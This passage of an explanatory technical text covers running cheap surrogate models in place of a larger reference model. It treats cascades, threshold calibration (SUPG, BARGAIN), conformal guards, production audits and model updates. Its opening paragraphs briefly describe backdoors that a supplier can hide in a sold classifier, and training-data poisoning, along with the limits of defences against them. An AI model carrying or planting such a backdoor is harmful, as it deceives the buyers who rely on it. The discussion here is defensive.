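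An engineer who builds her own surrogate therefore has much less reason to worry than a company that buys a cheap classifier advertised as a copy of its current model. Running more queries does not protect the buyer. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a supplier could prove it had run an agreed training procedure correctly, including how it chose its random numbers, but this requires a standard procedure and extra computation. Further training by the buyer may not remove the backdoor. Adding random noise to each input can disable it if the buyer knows the size of the secret alterations that trigger it, but a supplier who expects the noise can design a backdoor that still works.

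A later paper by Goldwasser and others (2025) covers removing backdoors without detecting them. Backdoors that an attacker plants by tampering with training data may be easier to deal with. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues thought that someone who can inspect the model could probably detect these backdoors, and the title of *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) also distinguishes them from the cryptographic kind.

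## Deciding at run time which inputs the surrogate may answer

A company can keep the reference model available and call it only for tickets the surrogate might get wrong. This requires a guard, a check that runs on every input and determines which system answers it.

The most common design is a cascade. The surrogate gives each answer a confidence score, such as the probability that a distilled network assigns to its top label. If the score is above a threshold, ρ, the company uses the surrogate's answer. Otherwise it calls the reference model. The two systems can then differ only on accepted inputs, so the disagreement rate of the whole cascade is

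(share of inputs accepted) × (disagreement rate on accepted inputs).

If the ticket engineer's network accepts 80% of tickets and gives a different answer from the model on 1% of those, the cascade sends the other 20% to the model and differs from it on 0.8% of all tickets. A lower threshold saves more calls but usually increases the number of differing answers.

A cascade works well only if the surrogate is less confident when it is wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested this for a cheap judge called Jev Choice on seven sets of ratings. On six of the sets, a correct verdict had higher confidence than an incorrect one 57% to 70% of the time. On the seventh it was 49%, no better than chance. Some models report almost the same confidence for everything. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested cascades for grading in education and found no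 threshold that brought the cascade built on Gemini Lite close to the large model's accuracy.

The share of calls a cascade can avoid also depends on how confident the reference model is. *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (2026) compared four cascade systems on two collections of text. A cascade could in principle avoid more than 95% of calls to the reference model when that model was confident in its answers, but less than 35% for every system when it was unsure. Tickets whose labels vary between runs of the reference model are therefore likely to still need it.

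### Choosing the threshold from a sample

A simple way to set ρ is to run the reference model on a random sample and take the lowest threshold that meets the target on that sample. Because this method tries many thresholds on the same sample, it can choose one that meets the target there only by chance. Kang, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies*, tested the method on searches for rare items, with a 90% target for precision, the share of returned items that really match. In one experiment, precision was below 65% in over half of 100 runs.

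The paper's own method, SUPG, adds a safety margin and samples more efficiently. One example is a search through nine months of video for hummingbirds, which appear in fewer than one frame in 1,000. A network that needs little compute scores each frame, and people check frames by hand to provide the reference answers. A uniform sample of 1,000 frames would contain about one hummingbird at most, so SUPG uses importance sampling, which draws high-scoring frames more often.

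How much more often depends on how far the scores can be trusted. If a(x) is the probability that frame x matches and w(x) is the probability of drawing it, the part of the estimate's variance that depends on w is proportional to

Σ a(x)/w(x), summed over all frames.

This is smallest when w(x) is proportional to the square root of a(x). A frame with a score of 0.81 then comes up nine times as often as one with a score of 0.01, instead of 81 times. SUPG also draws a tenth of its sample uniformly, in case the scores are bad.

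SUPG calculates its safety margin with the normal approximation, which is exact only for an infinitely large sample. Kang and colleagues found it good enough above about 100 samples. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) shows that the approximation can fail badly and proposes BARGAIN, a method whose guarantee holds for any sample size.

### How BARGAIN works

BARGAIN can aim for a given precision, for a given recall (the share of all matching items that it finds), or for a given rate of agreement with the reference model. For agreement, it works as follows:

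1. The surrogate answers every record in the dataset and gives each answer a confidence score. BARGAIN takes 20 evenly spaced percentiles of these scores as candidate thresholds.
2. It starts with the highest threshold, draws a random record from those above it, and asks the reference model for the answer.
3. After each answer, it tests whether the surrogate's agreement above this threshold is high enough. If the test passes, BARGAIN moves down to the next threshold and reuses the answers it already has.
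4. If the test hasn't passed after a minimum number of answers and the result looks too close to settle cheaply, BARGAIN stops and returns the last threshold that passed.
5. The surrogate's answers stand for the records above that threshold, except those already sampled. The reference model answers the rest.

The number of calls therefore adapts to the data, and BARGAIN uses few of them on low-scoring records that it will send to the reference model anyway.

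The test in step 3 works like a series of bets. A bettor starts with a balance of 1 and bets, before each answer, that the two systems will match. Let X be 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, let T be the required agreement, and let λ be the stake. Each answer multiplies the balance by

1 + λ(X − T).

If the true agreement is below T, the bettor loses on average, and the chance that the balance ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. So the test passes when the balance reaches 1/δ. For T = 90% and δ = 10%, the largest stake allowed is 0.83, so each match multiplies the balance by 1.083 and each mismatch cuts it to a quarter. The balance reaches 10 after 29 matches in a row, or after 47 matches and one mismatch. A conventional test would need only 22 matches in a row, but the engineer would have to fix the sample size in advance and look at the result once, whereas the betting test lets her look after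 every answer.

The procedure gives the guarantee

Pr[(1/n) · Σ 1[ŷ_i = f(x_i)] ≥ T] ≥ 1 − δ,

where x_1 to x_n are the records in the dataset and ŷ_i is the answer that the cascade returns for x_i. The probability concerns the random samples that BARGAIN draws.

Because BARGAIN tests the 20 thresholds in falling order, it doesn't need the correction that the engineer's 100 programs required. To return any threshold that misses the target, it must first wrongly pass the highest one that does, and the chance of this is at most δ.

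The guarantee covers the cascade's answers as a whole, including those from the reference model, which match by definition. If the surrogate answers a share s of the records, its own agreement on them only has to be

1 − (1 − T)/s.

If the target T is 90% over all records, counting the larger system's answers as correct, and the surrogate answers a share s of 50%, the surrogate needs to get only 80% of its own records right. If it answers a tenth of the records or fewer, it could get every one of them wrong and the target would still be met. An owner who cares about the customers receiving the surrogate's answers should apply T only to the records the surrogate answers, which will usually mean letting it answer fewer.

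### Results on eight datasets

Zeighami and colleagues compared BARGAIN with a version of SUPG they had adapted to agreement targets. Each task was a yes/no question. On the first four datasets in the table, GPT-4o-mini was the surrogate and GPT-4o the reference. On the others, the surrogates were older kinds of neural network. The target was 90% agreement with a failure probability of 10%. The last three columns show the share of reference calls avoided, averaged over 50 runs.

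| Dataset | Records | Agreement if the surrogate always gives the commoner answer | SUPG | BARGAIN, one threshold | BARGAIN, one per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game reviews | 855 | 77% | 3.2% | 41.8% | 36.7% |
| Court opinions | 1,000 | 59% | 24.4% | 48.0% | 58.6% |
| Screenplays | 1,000 | 78% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 11.1% |
| Wikipedia discussions | 1,000 | 75% | 4.4% | 48.1% | 42.9% |
| OntoNotes (text) | 11,165 | 98% | 73.5% | 97.7% | 98.9% |
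| ImageNet (photos) | 50,000 | 99.9% | 84.7% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| TACRED (text) | 22,631 | 98% | 80.1% | 97.0% | 99.2% |
| Street video | 973,085 | 71% | 7.5% | 65.3% | 75.7% |

On average, BARGAIN with one threshold per label avoided 65% of the calls, and SUPG avoided 35%. But the three best results come from datasets on which a program that always answers "no" would exceed the 90% target. The four language-model tasks are a better guide for the ticket engineer, and on those BARGAIN avoided between none and 59% of the calls. On screenplays it avoided almost none, though it still met its target. When GPT-4o-mini's confidence is uninformative, the guarantee holds because GPT-4o answers nearly every input.

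### When the inputs that matter are rare

For rare inputs, recall is a more useful target than agreement. The support company might want to find at least 90% of the tickets that report stolen accounts, even if it has to review some false alarms.

Zeighami and colleagues tested how SUPG handles such targets in a bad case by altering the ImageNet data. The task was to find hummingbirds, which appear in about 50 of the 50,000 photos. They relabelled a block of 100 photos with neighbouring scores as matches, first at the lowest scores and then at other positions in repeat experiments. The planted photos made up about two-thirds of all matches, and SUPG's samples could easily miss them. SUPG fell short of its target more than 75% of the time, although the stated failure probability was 10%. This dataset was deliberately difficult, but SUPG also missed a recall target on the unaltered OntoNotes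 data.

BARGAIN can keep its promise in such cases, but at a high price. Zeighami and colleagues prove that the price is unavoidable for a large family of methods. Suppose a method draws k records independently, never giving a lower-scoring record a better chance than a higher-scoring one, and guarantees a recall of at least 50% on every possible dataset with n records and n⁺ matches. Then, with probability at least

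(1 − n⁺/n)^k − δ,

its precision is no better than about n⁺/n, which is what it would get by returning everything.

The proof compares a dataset whose n⁺ lowest-scoring records contain few matches or none with a second dataset where those records are all matches. The chance that k samples include none of these records is at least (1 − n⁺/n)^k, and in that case the method can't distinguish the datasets. To be safe on the second dataset, it must also return the low-scoring records on the first.

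With 400 samples, one match per 1,000 records and δ = 10%, the formula gives 57%. On the real ImageNet data, the version of BARGAIN with the full recall guarantee averaged 0.1% precision, so it was returning almost the whole dataset. Zeighami and colleagues therefore offer a weaker guarantee that ignores matches in score ranges where fewer than 2% of records match. With this guarantee, precision rose to 97.8%. The support company would have to decide whether it can accept the weaker guarantee, since a stolen-account report that the surrogate scores as harmless is the kind of match that guarantee ignores.

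### What changes after calibration

BARGAIN's guarantee covers only the records from which it sampled. If the engineer sets a threshold on last year's archive and uses it on next month's tickets, the guarantee no longer applies. Kang and colleagues tested this kind of reuse by choosing thresholds on fully labelled datasets and then applying them to changed ones, with a target of 95%. On video of the same street from another day, precision and recall both fell to 89%. On photos with artificial fog, precision was 77% and recall 54%. When SUPG could draw new reference answers from the changed data, it met the target in every case.

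The guarantee is also an average over all tickets. A 90% target lets one ticket in ten differ from the model's label, so if stolen accounts are 2% of tickets, the cascade could misfile all of them and still meet the target. Setting a separate threshold for each label makes the guarantee hold separately for the tickets that the surrogate gives each label. Stolen-account reports that the surrogate files under "none of these" can still be missed, because that group can contain enough ordinary tickets to meet the target without them.

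### Guards that measure distance from known inputs

A keyword program has no confidence score, and a network can give a high score to an input unlike anything in its training data. Another kind of guard measures how far the input is from the construction examples, without using the surrogate's answer. For tickets, a simple measure is the fraction of three-letter sequences that a new ticket and its nearest construction example do not have in common.

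Split conformal calibration turns such a measure into an accept-or-refuse rule:

1. The engineer chooses a strangeness score, s(x), and a rate, α, at which she will tolerate needless refusals.
2. She computes s for n calibration tickets that she did not use to build the program or its list of known tickets.
3. She sorts the n scores and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold q.
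4. The guard accepts a new ticket if s(x) ≤ q and sends it to the reference model otherwise.

With 99 calibration tickets and α = 10%, q is the 90th smallest score. If a new ticket comes from the same source as the calibration tickets, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among them. It exceeds q in ten of those positions, so the guard refuses it at most 10% of the time.

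This argument requires the new ticket and the calibration tickets to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) also points out that the standard guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. With 99 calibration tickets, her own guard could easily refuse anywhere from about 5% to 16% of familiar tickets. Some methods give a stronger guarantee for a particular calibration set, but they detect fewer outliers.

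*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) describes its method as controlling the chance of rejecting a genuine inlier, an input that belongs to the familiar distribution. The method does not limit how many unfamiliar inputs the guard accepts, or how often the surrogate is wrong about them. A Portuguese ticket would share few letter sequences with English ones, so the guard would probably reject it. "Please don't cancel my plan" shares most of its letter sequences with "Please cancel my plan", so the guard would probably accept it, and a keyword rule for "cancel" would classify it as a cancellation request.

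Raising α lowers q, which makes the guard stricter. The company then pays for more calls on familiar tickets and catches more unfamiliar ones, but nobody can calculate in advance how many more unfamiliar tickets it will catch.

Conformal methods can also replace the confidence threshold. In *Conformal Cascade* (2026), each model produces a set of plausible answers, calibrated to omit the correct answer for at most a fraction α of inputs. The cascade accepts an answer if it is the only one in the set, and otherwise passes the input to the next model. With K models, the accepting model's set contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − Kα, or 90% for two models and α = 5%. This guarantee does cover errors, but it still assumes that new inputs resemble the calibration data, and it averages over accepted and refused inputs together. If the first model accepts only one ticket in ten,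 half of its accepted answers could be wrong, because those errors would make up only 5% of all tickets.

### A guard that let in the wrong tickets

In *AUTO*, Jaber and Jaber (2026) tested a complete system with a distance guard. AUTO records an AI agent's answers, builds a program or small decision tree that reproduces them, and puts this surrogate into service behind a guard based on three-letter sequences. When the guard refuses an input, the reference model answers it, and AUTO adds that answer to the record. After eight new distinct inputs, AUTO builds a new surrogate, which replaces the old one only if it passes a comparison with the recorded answers.

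The experiment used 300 support tickets whose range of categories widened at three scheduled points. The agent used gpt-5.4-mini. The experiment compared the surrogate's answers in three set-ups with the labels the tickets were designed to have.

| Guard | What answers refused tickets | Tickets the surrogate answered | Answers that differ from the intended label | Total cost, US cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
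| Loose (α = 0.1) | a generic model call | 272 | 48.9% | 0.78 |
| Tighter (α = 0.4) | a generic model call | 194 | 28.4% | 3.34 |
| Tighter (α = 0.4) | the original agent | 253 | 53.8% | 0.28 |

With the loose guard, the system would have seemed to an operator to be working well, because it answered 91% of the tickets cheaply and raised no errors. But almost half of those answers were wrong, and it labelled 32 security tickets as bugs. Tightening the guard reduced the share of wrong answers to 28.4%, but the total cost was nearly twice the estimated 1.77 cents for sending every ticket to the agent. The generic model also used labels that weren't on the agent's list, so AUTO's own checks rejected three of its attempts to build a new version.

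Jaber and Jaber consider the third set-up the successful one. It cost 6.4 times less than using the agent for everything, and the surrogate matched the agent's answers on 96.9% of inputs that AUTO had already recorded. But it was the worst of the three by the measure they used for the other two, because 53.8% of its answers differed from the intended labels. The agent could assign only three labels and the test had six, so a faithful copy of the agent would get many tickets wrong.

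The 96.9% also covers only 128 of the surrogate's 253 answers. The other 125 were to tickets that AUTO had never recorded but the guard admitted anyway, and nobody ran the agent on those. The 128 covered answers include about four mismatches, so agreement over all 253 could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

In the third change of categories, the new tickets were about fraud and used much the same words as old billing tickets. The guard admitted most of them and refused too few for AUTO to collect the eight new inputs it needed to build another version. In a separate test, one variant of the ticket guard admitted two of five unfamiliar inputs and another admitted three.

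The experiment is small, with only 56 distinct texts among its 300 tickets. Jaber and Jaber, who work at RightNow AI, the start-up that publishes the system, designed the texts and chose how often they would repeat. They conclude that calibration and a faithful reference, rather than the model's capability, decide whether a cheap system stays correct. The three runs are consistent with the first part of that conclusion, but all used the same agent, so they don't test whether a more capable one would have helped. The failures don't depend on the size of the test, but a larger one would give a better estimate of how common they are in real traffic.

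### Promotion and demotion in production

*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) reports on a much larger system at Microsoft that resolves tens of thousands of network incidents a month. Its guard works at the level of whole procedures. Unfamiliar incidents go to an AI agent, and once the agent has handled a kind of incident reliably, ordinary code takes over that kind in two stages.

| Promotion | Evidence required by default |
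|---|---|
| From the agent to a fixed procedure that calls the model for some steps | 10 successful runs, no safety violations, the same actions in at least 90% of runs, all automatically written tests passed, no recent human override |
| From that procedure to code that never calls the model | 50 successful runs, at least 99% consistency in the model's classifications, a rule that covers all the variation seen so far, all tests passed without the model, human review |

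Over eight months, the share of incidents that code handled alone rose from zero to about 45%. Another 30% used the mixed procedure, and 25% still went to the agent. The cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled, so total spending fell by around 40% or more. Fewer than 5% of the automatic repairs were false positives. These figures come from one organisation, where the author works, and there was no control group. Changes in model prices or in the mix of incidents could explain part of the saving.

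The thresholds are also less strict than they look. Ten independent successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, and even 50 are too few to establish 99% consistency. The human review and the tests may supply the missing evidence, but Malik acknowledges that the system can promote a procedure after too few cases.

The system demotes a procedure if it crashes, breaks a safety rule or fails one of its tests. In one case, a firmware update changed the format of a command's output so that the code could no longer read it. The system returned the procedure to the mixed stage, where the model handled the new format, and promoted it again after a series of clean runs. This worked because the code failed visibly. If the update had kept the format but changed what one of the numbers meant, the code might have kept running and taken the wrong action.

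### Auditing the accepted inputs

To find silent errors, the company also has to run the reference model on some of the inputs that the guard accepts. For a random 1% of accepted tickets, the software runs both systems and records whether they agree. A one-off validation, like the one Trooskens and colleagues used for generated code, can't detect a problem that begins later.

Suppose the surrogate accepts 100,000 tickets a day and disagrees with the reference model on 0.1% of them, or 100 tickets. A 1% audit checks 1,000 tickets a day and finds one disagreement on average, but it finds none on 37% of days.

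| Disagreement rate on accepted tickets | Disagreements a day | Found by a 1% audit, on average | Chance of finding at least one that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | over 99.9% |

A jump from 0.1% to 1% would stand out on the first day. If the rate only doubled, to 0.2%, the engineer would need about two weeks of audits to reliably tell the change from chance. A day without any disagreements would show only that the rate is probably below 0.3%, or 300 tickets a day.

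Errors in small groups of tickets take longer to find. If 20 tickets a day are of a new kind and the surrogate misfiles all of them, it takes 15 days to have a 95% chance of auditing one. The engineer can find such errors sooner by auditing some tickets at a higher rate, such as those just inside the guard's threshold, those whose label would do more harm if wrong, or those about a new product. To estimate the overall disagreement rate, she then counts each disagreement as 1/a tickets, where a is that ticket's audit rate. This requires an audit rate above zero for every accepted ticket.

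She should also decide in advance what result will trigger action. If she compares each day's count with a limit that chance alone exceeds on 5% of days, she will have about 18 false alarms a year. BARGAIN's betting test solves this problem too, because it stays valid however often she checks the count. She can run it in the opposite direction, betting that the disagreement rate is above the agreed maximum.

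Checking the surrogate on refused tickets can't replace the audit, even though the company has already paid for the reference model's answers to them, because the surrogate's errors on those tickets never reach a customer. Suppose the guard refuses 10,000 tickets a day, and the surrogate would have mislabelled 3,000 of them, all of which the cascade corrects. Suppose the surrogate also mislabels 100 of the tickets the guard accepts. Those 100 errors do reach customers, and the records of refused tickets contain none of them.

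Refused tickets can't serve as a stand-in either, since the guard selected them for being different. After retraining, the surrogate might improve on them and get worse on the accepted ones. Retraining only on refused tickets also leaves the guard's mistakes in place, because a kind of ticket that the guard wrongly admits never enters the training data. This happened with AUTO's fraud tickets. The engineer should therefore add audited tickets to the training data too, except for a random portion kept to measure the next version.

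When an audit finds a disagreement, the engineer should first rerun the reference model a few times, in case its first answer was unusual. If the disagreement persists, she can search the archive for similar tickets and run both systems on those. One audited ticket whose request comes after the 1,000th character would be enough for her to find the cut-off in her program.

### When the reference model changes

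The audit compares the surrogate with the current version of the reference model. If the provider updates the model, the disagreement rate may jump even though the surrogate and the tickets haven't changed. To check whether an update caused a jump, the engineer needs a fixed set of old tickets with the model's recorded answers, ideally from several runs each. If the daily audit goes from one disagreement in 1,000 to 20, she can rerun the model on 1,000 of the old tickets. If about 20 answers differ from the recorded ones by more than the usual variation between runs, the update is probably the cause. If almost none differ, she should look for a change in the tickets or a fault in the surrogate.

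Using a dated version of the model, where the provider offers one, prevents most unexpected changes. Jaber and Jaber used a dated version of gpt-5.4-mini. Providers eventually retire dated versions, so this only postpones the change to a date the company can plan for.

Updating the larger model creates a further problem for a cascade, because the surrogate keeps answering accepted tickets as the old model did while refused tickets get the new model's answers. Two customers with nearly the same request may then be treated differently because one of them used an unusual word. The company has to choose which behaviour it wants. If it prefers the old one, it can measure the surrogate against the recorded answers and, if possible, keep using the old model for refused tickets. If people who read a sample of the differing answers prefer the new model's, the engineer should relabel all the construction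 examples with the new model and rebuild the surrogate, since mixing old and new labels would train it on conflicting standards.

She then has to recalibrate a BARGAIN threshold with answers from the new model, because the threshold depends on how often the surrogate agrees with the reference. A distance guard's threshold depends only on the tickets, so its guarantee about needless refusals still holds. But the surrogate may now disagree with the reference on tickets the guard accepts, and she can detect this only by collecting new answers from the reference model.

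If the provider is about to retire the model, the engineer should collect its outputs while she can still call it. She should run it several times on a large random sample of recent tickets, extra tickets from rare classes, and tickets that earlier searches turned up, and save the token probabilities if the provider returns them. She should also run the replacement model on the same tickets to see how much the two models differ and on which kinds of ticket.

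Once the old model is retired, nobody can measure the surrogate's fidelity to it on a new kind of ticket. The company can still audit accepted tickets against the replacement model or people's labels, but this measures agreement with a different standard. The company also needs the replacement model or staff to answer the tickets that the guard refuses. Without either, the surrogate would have to answer those too.
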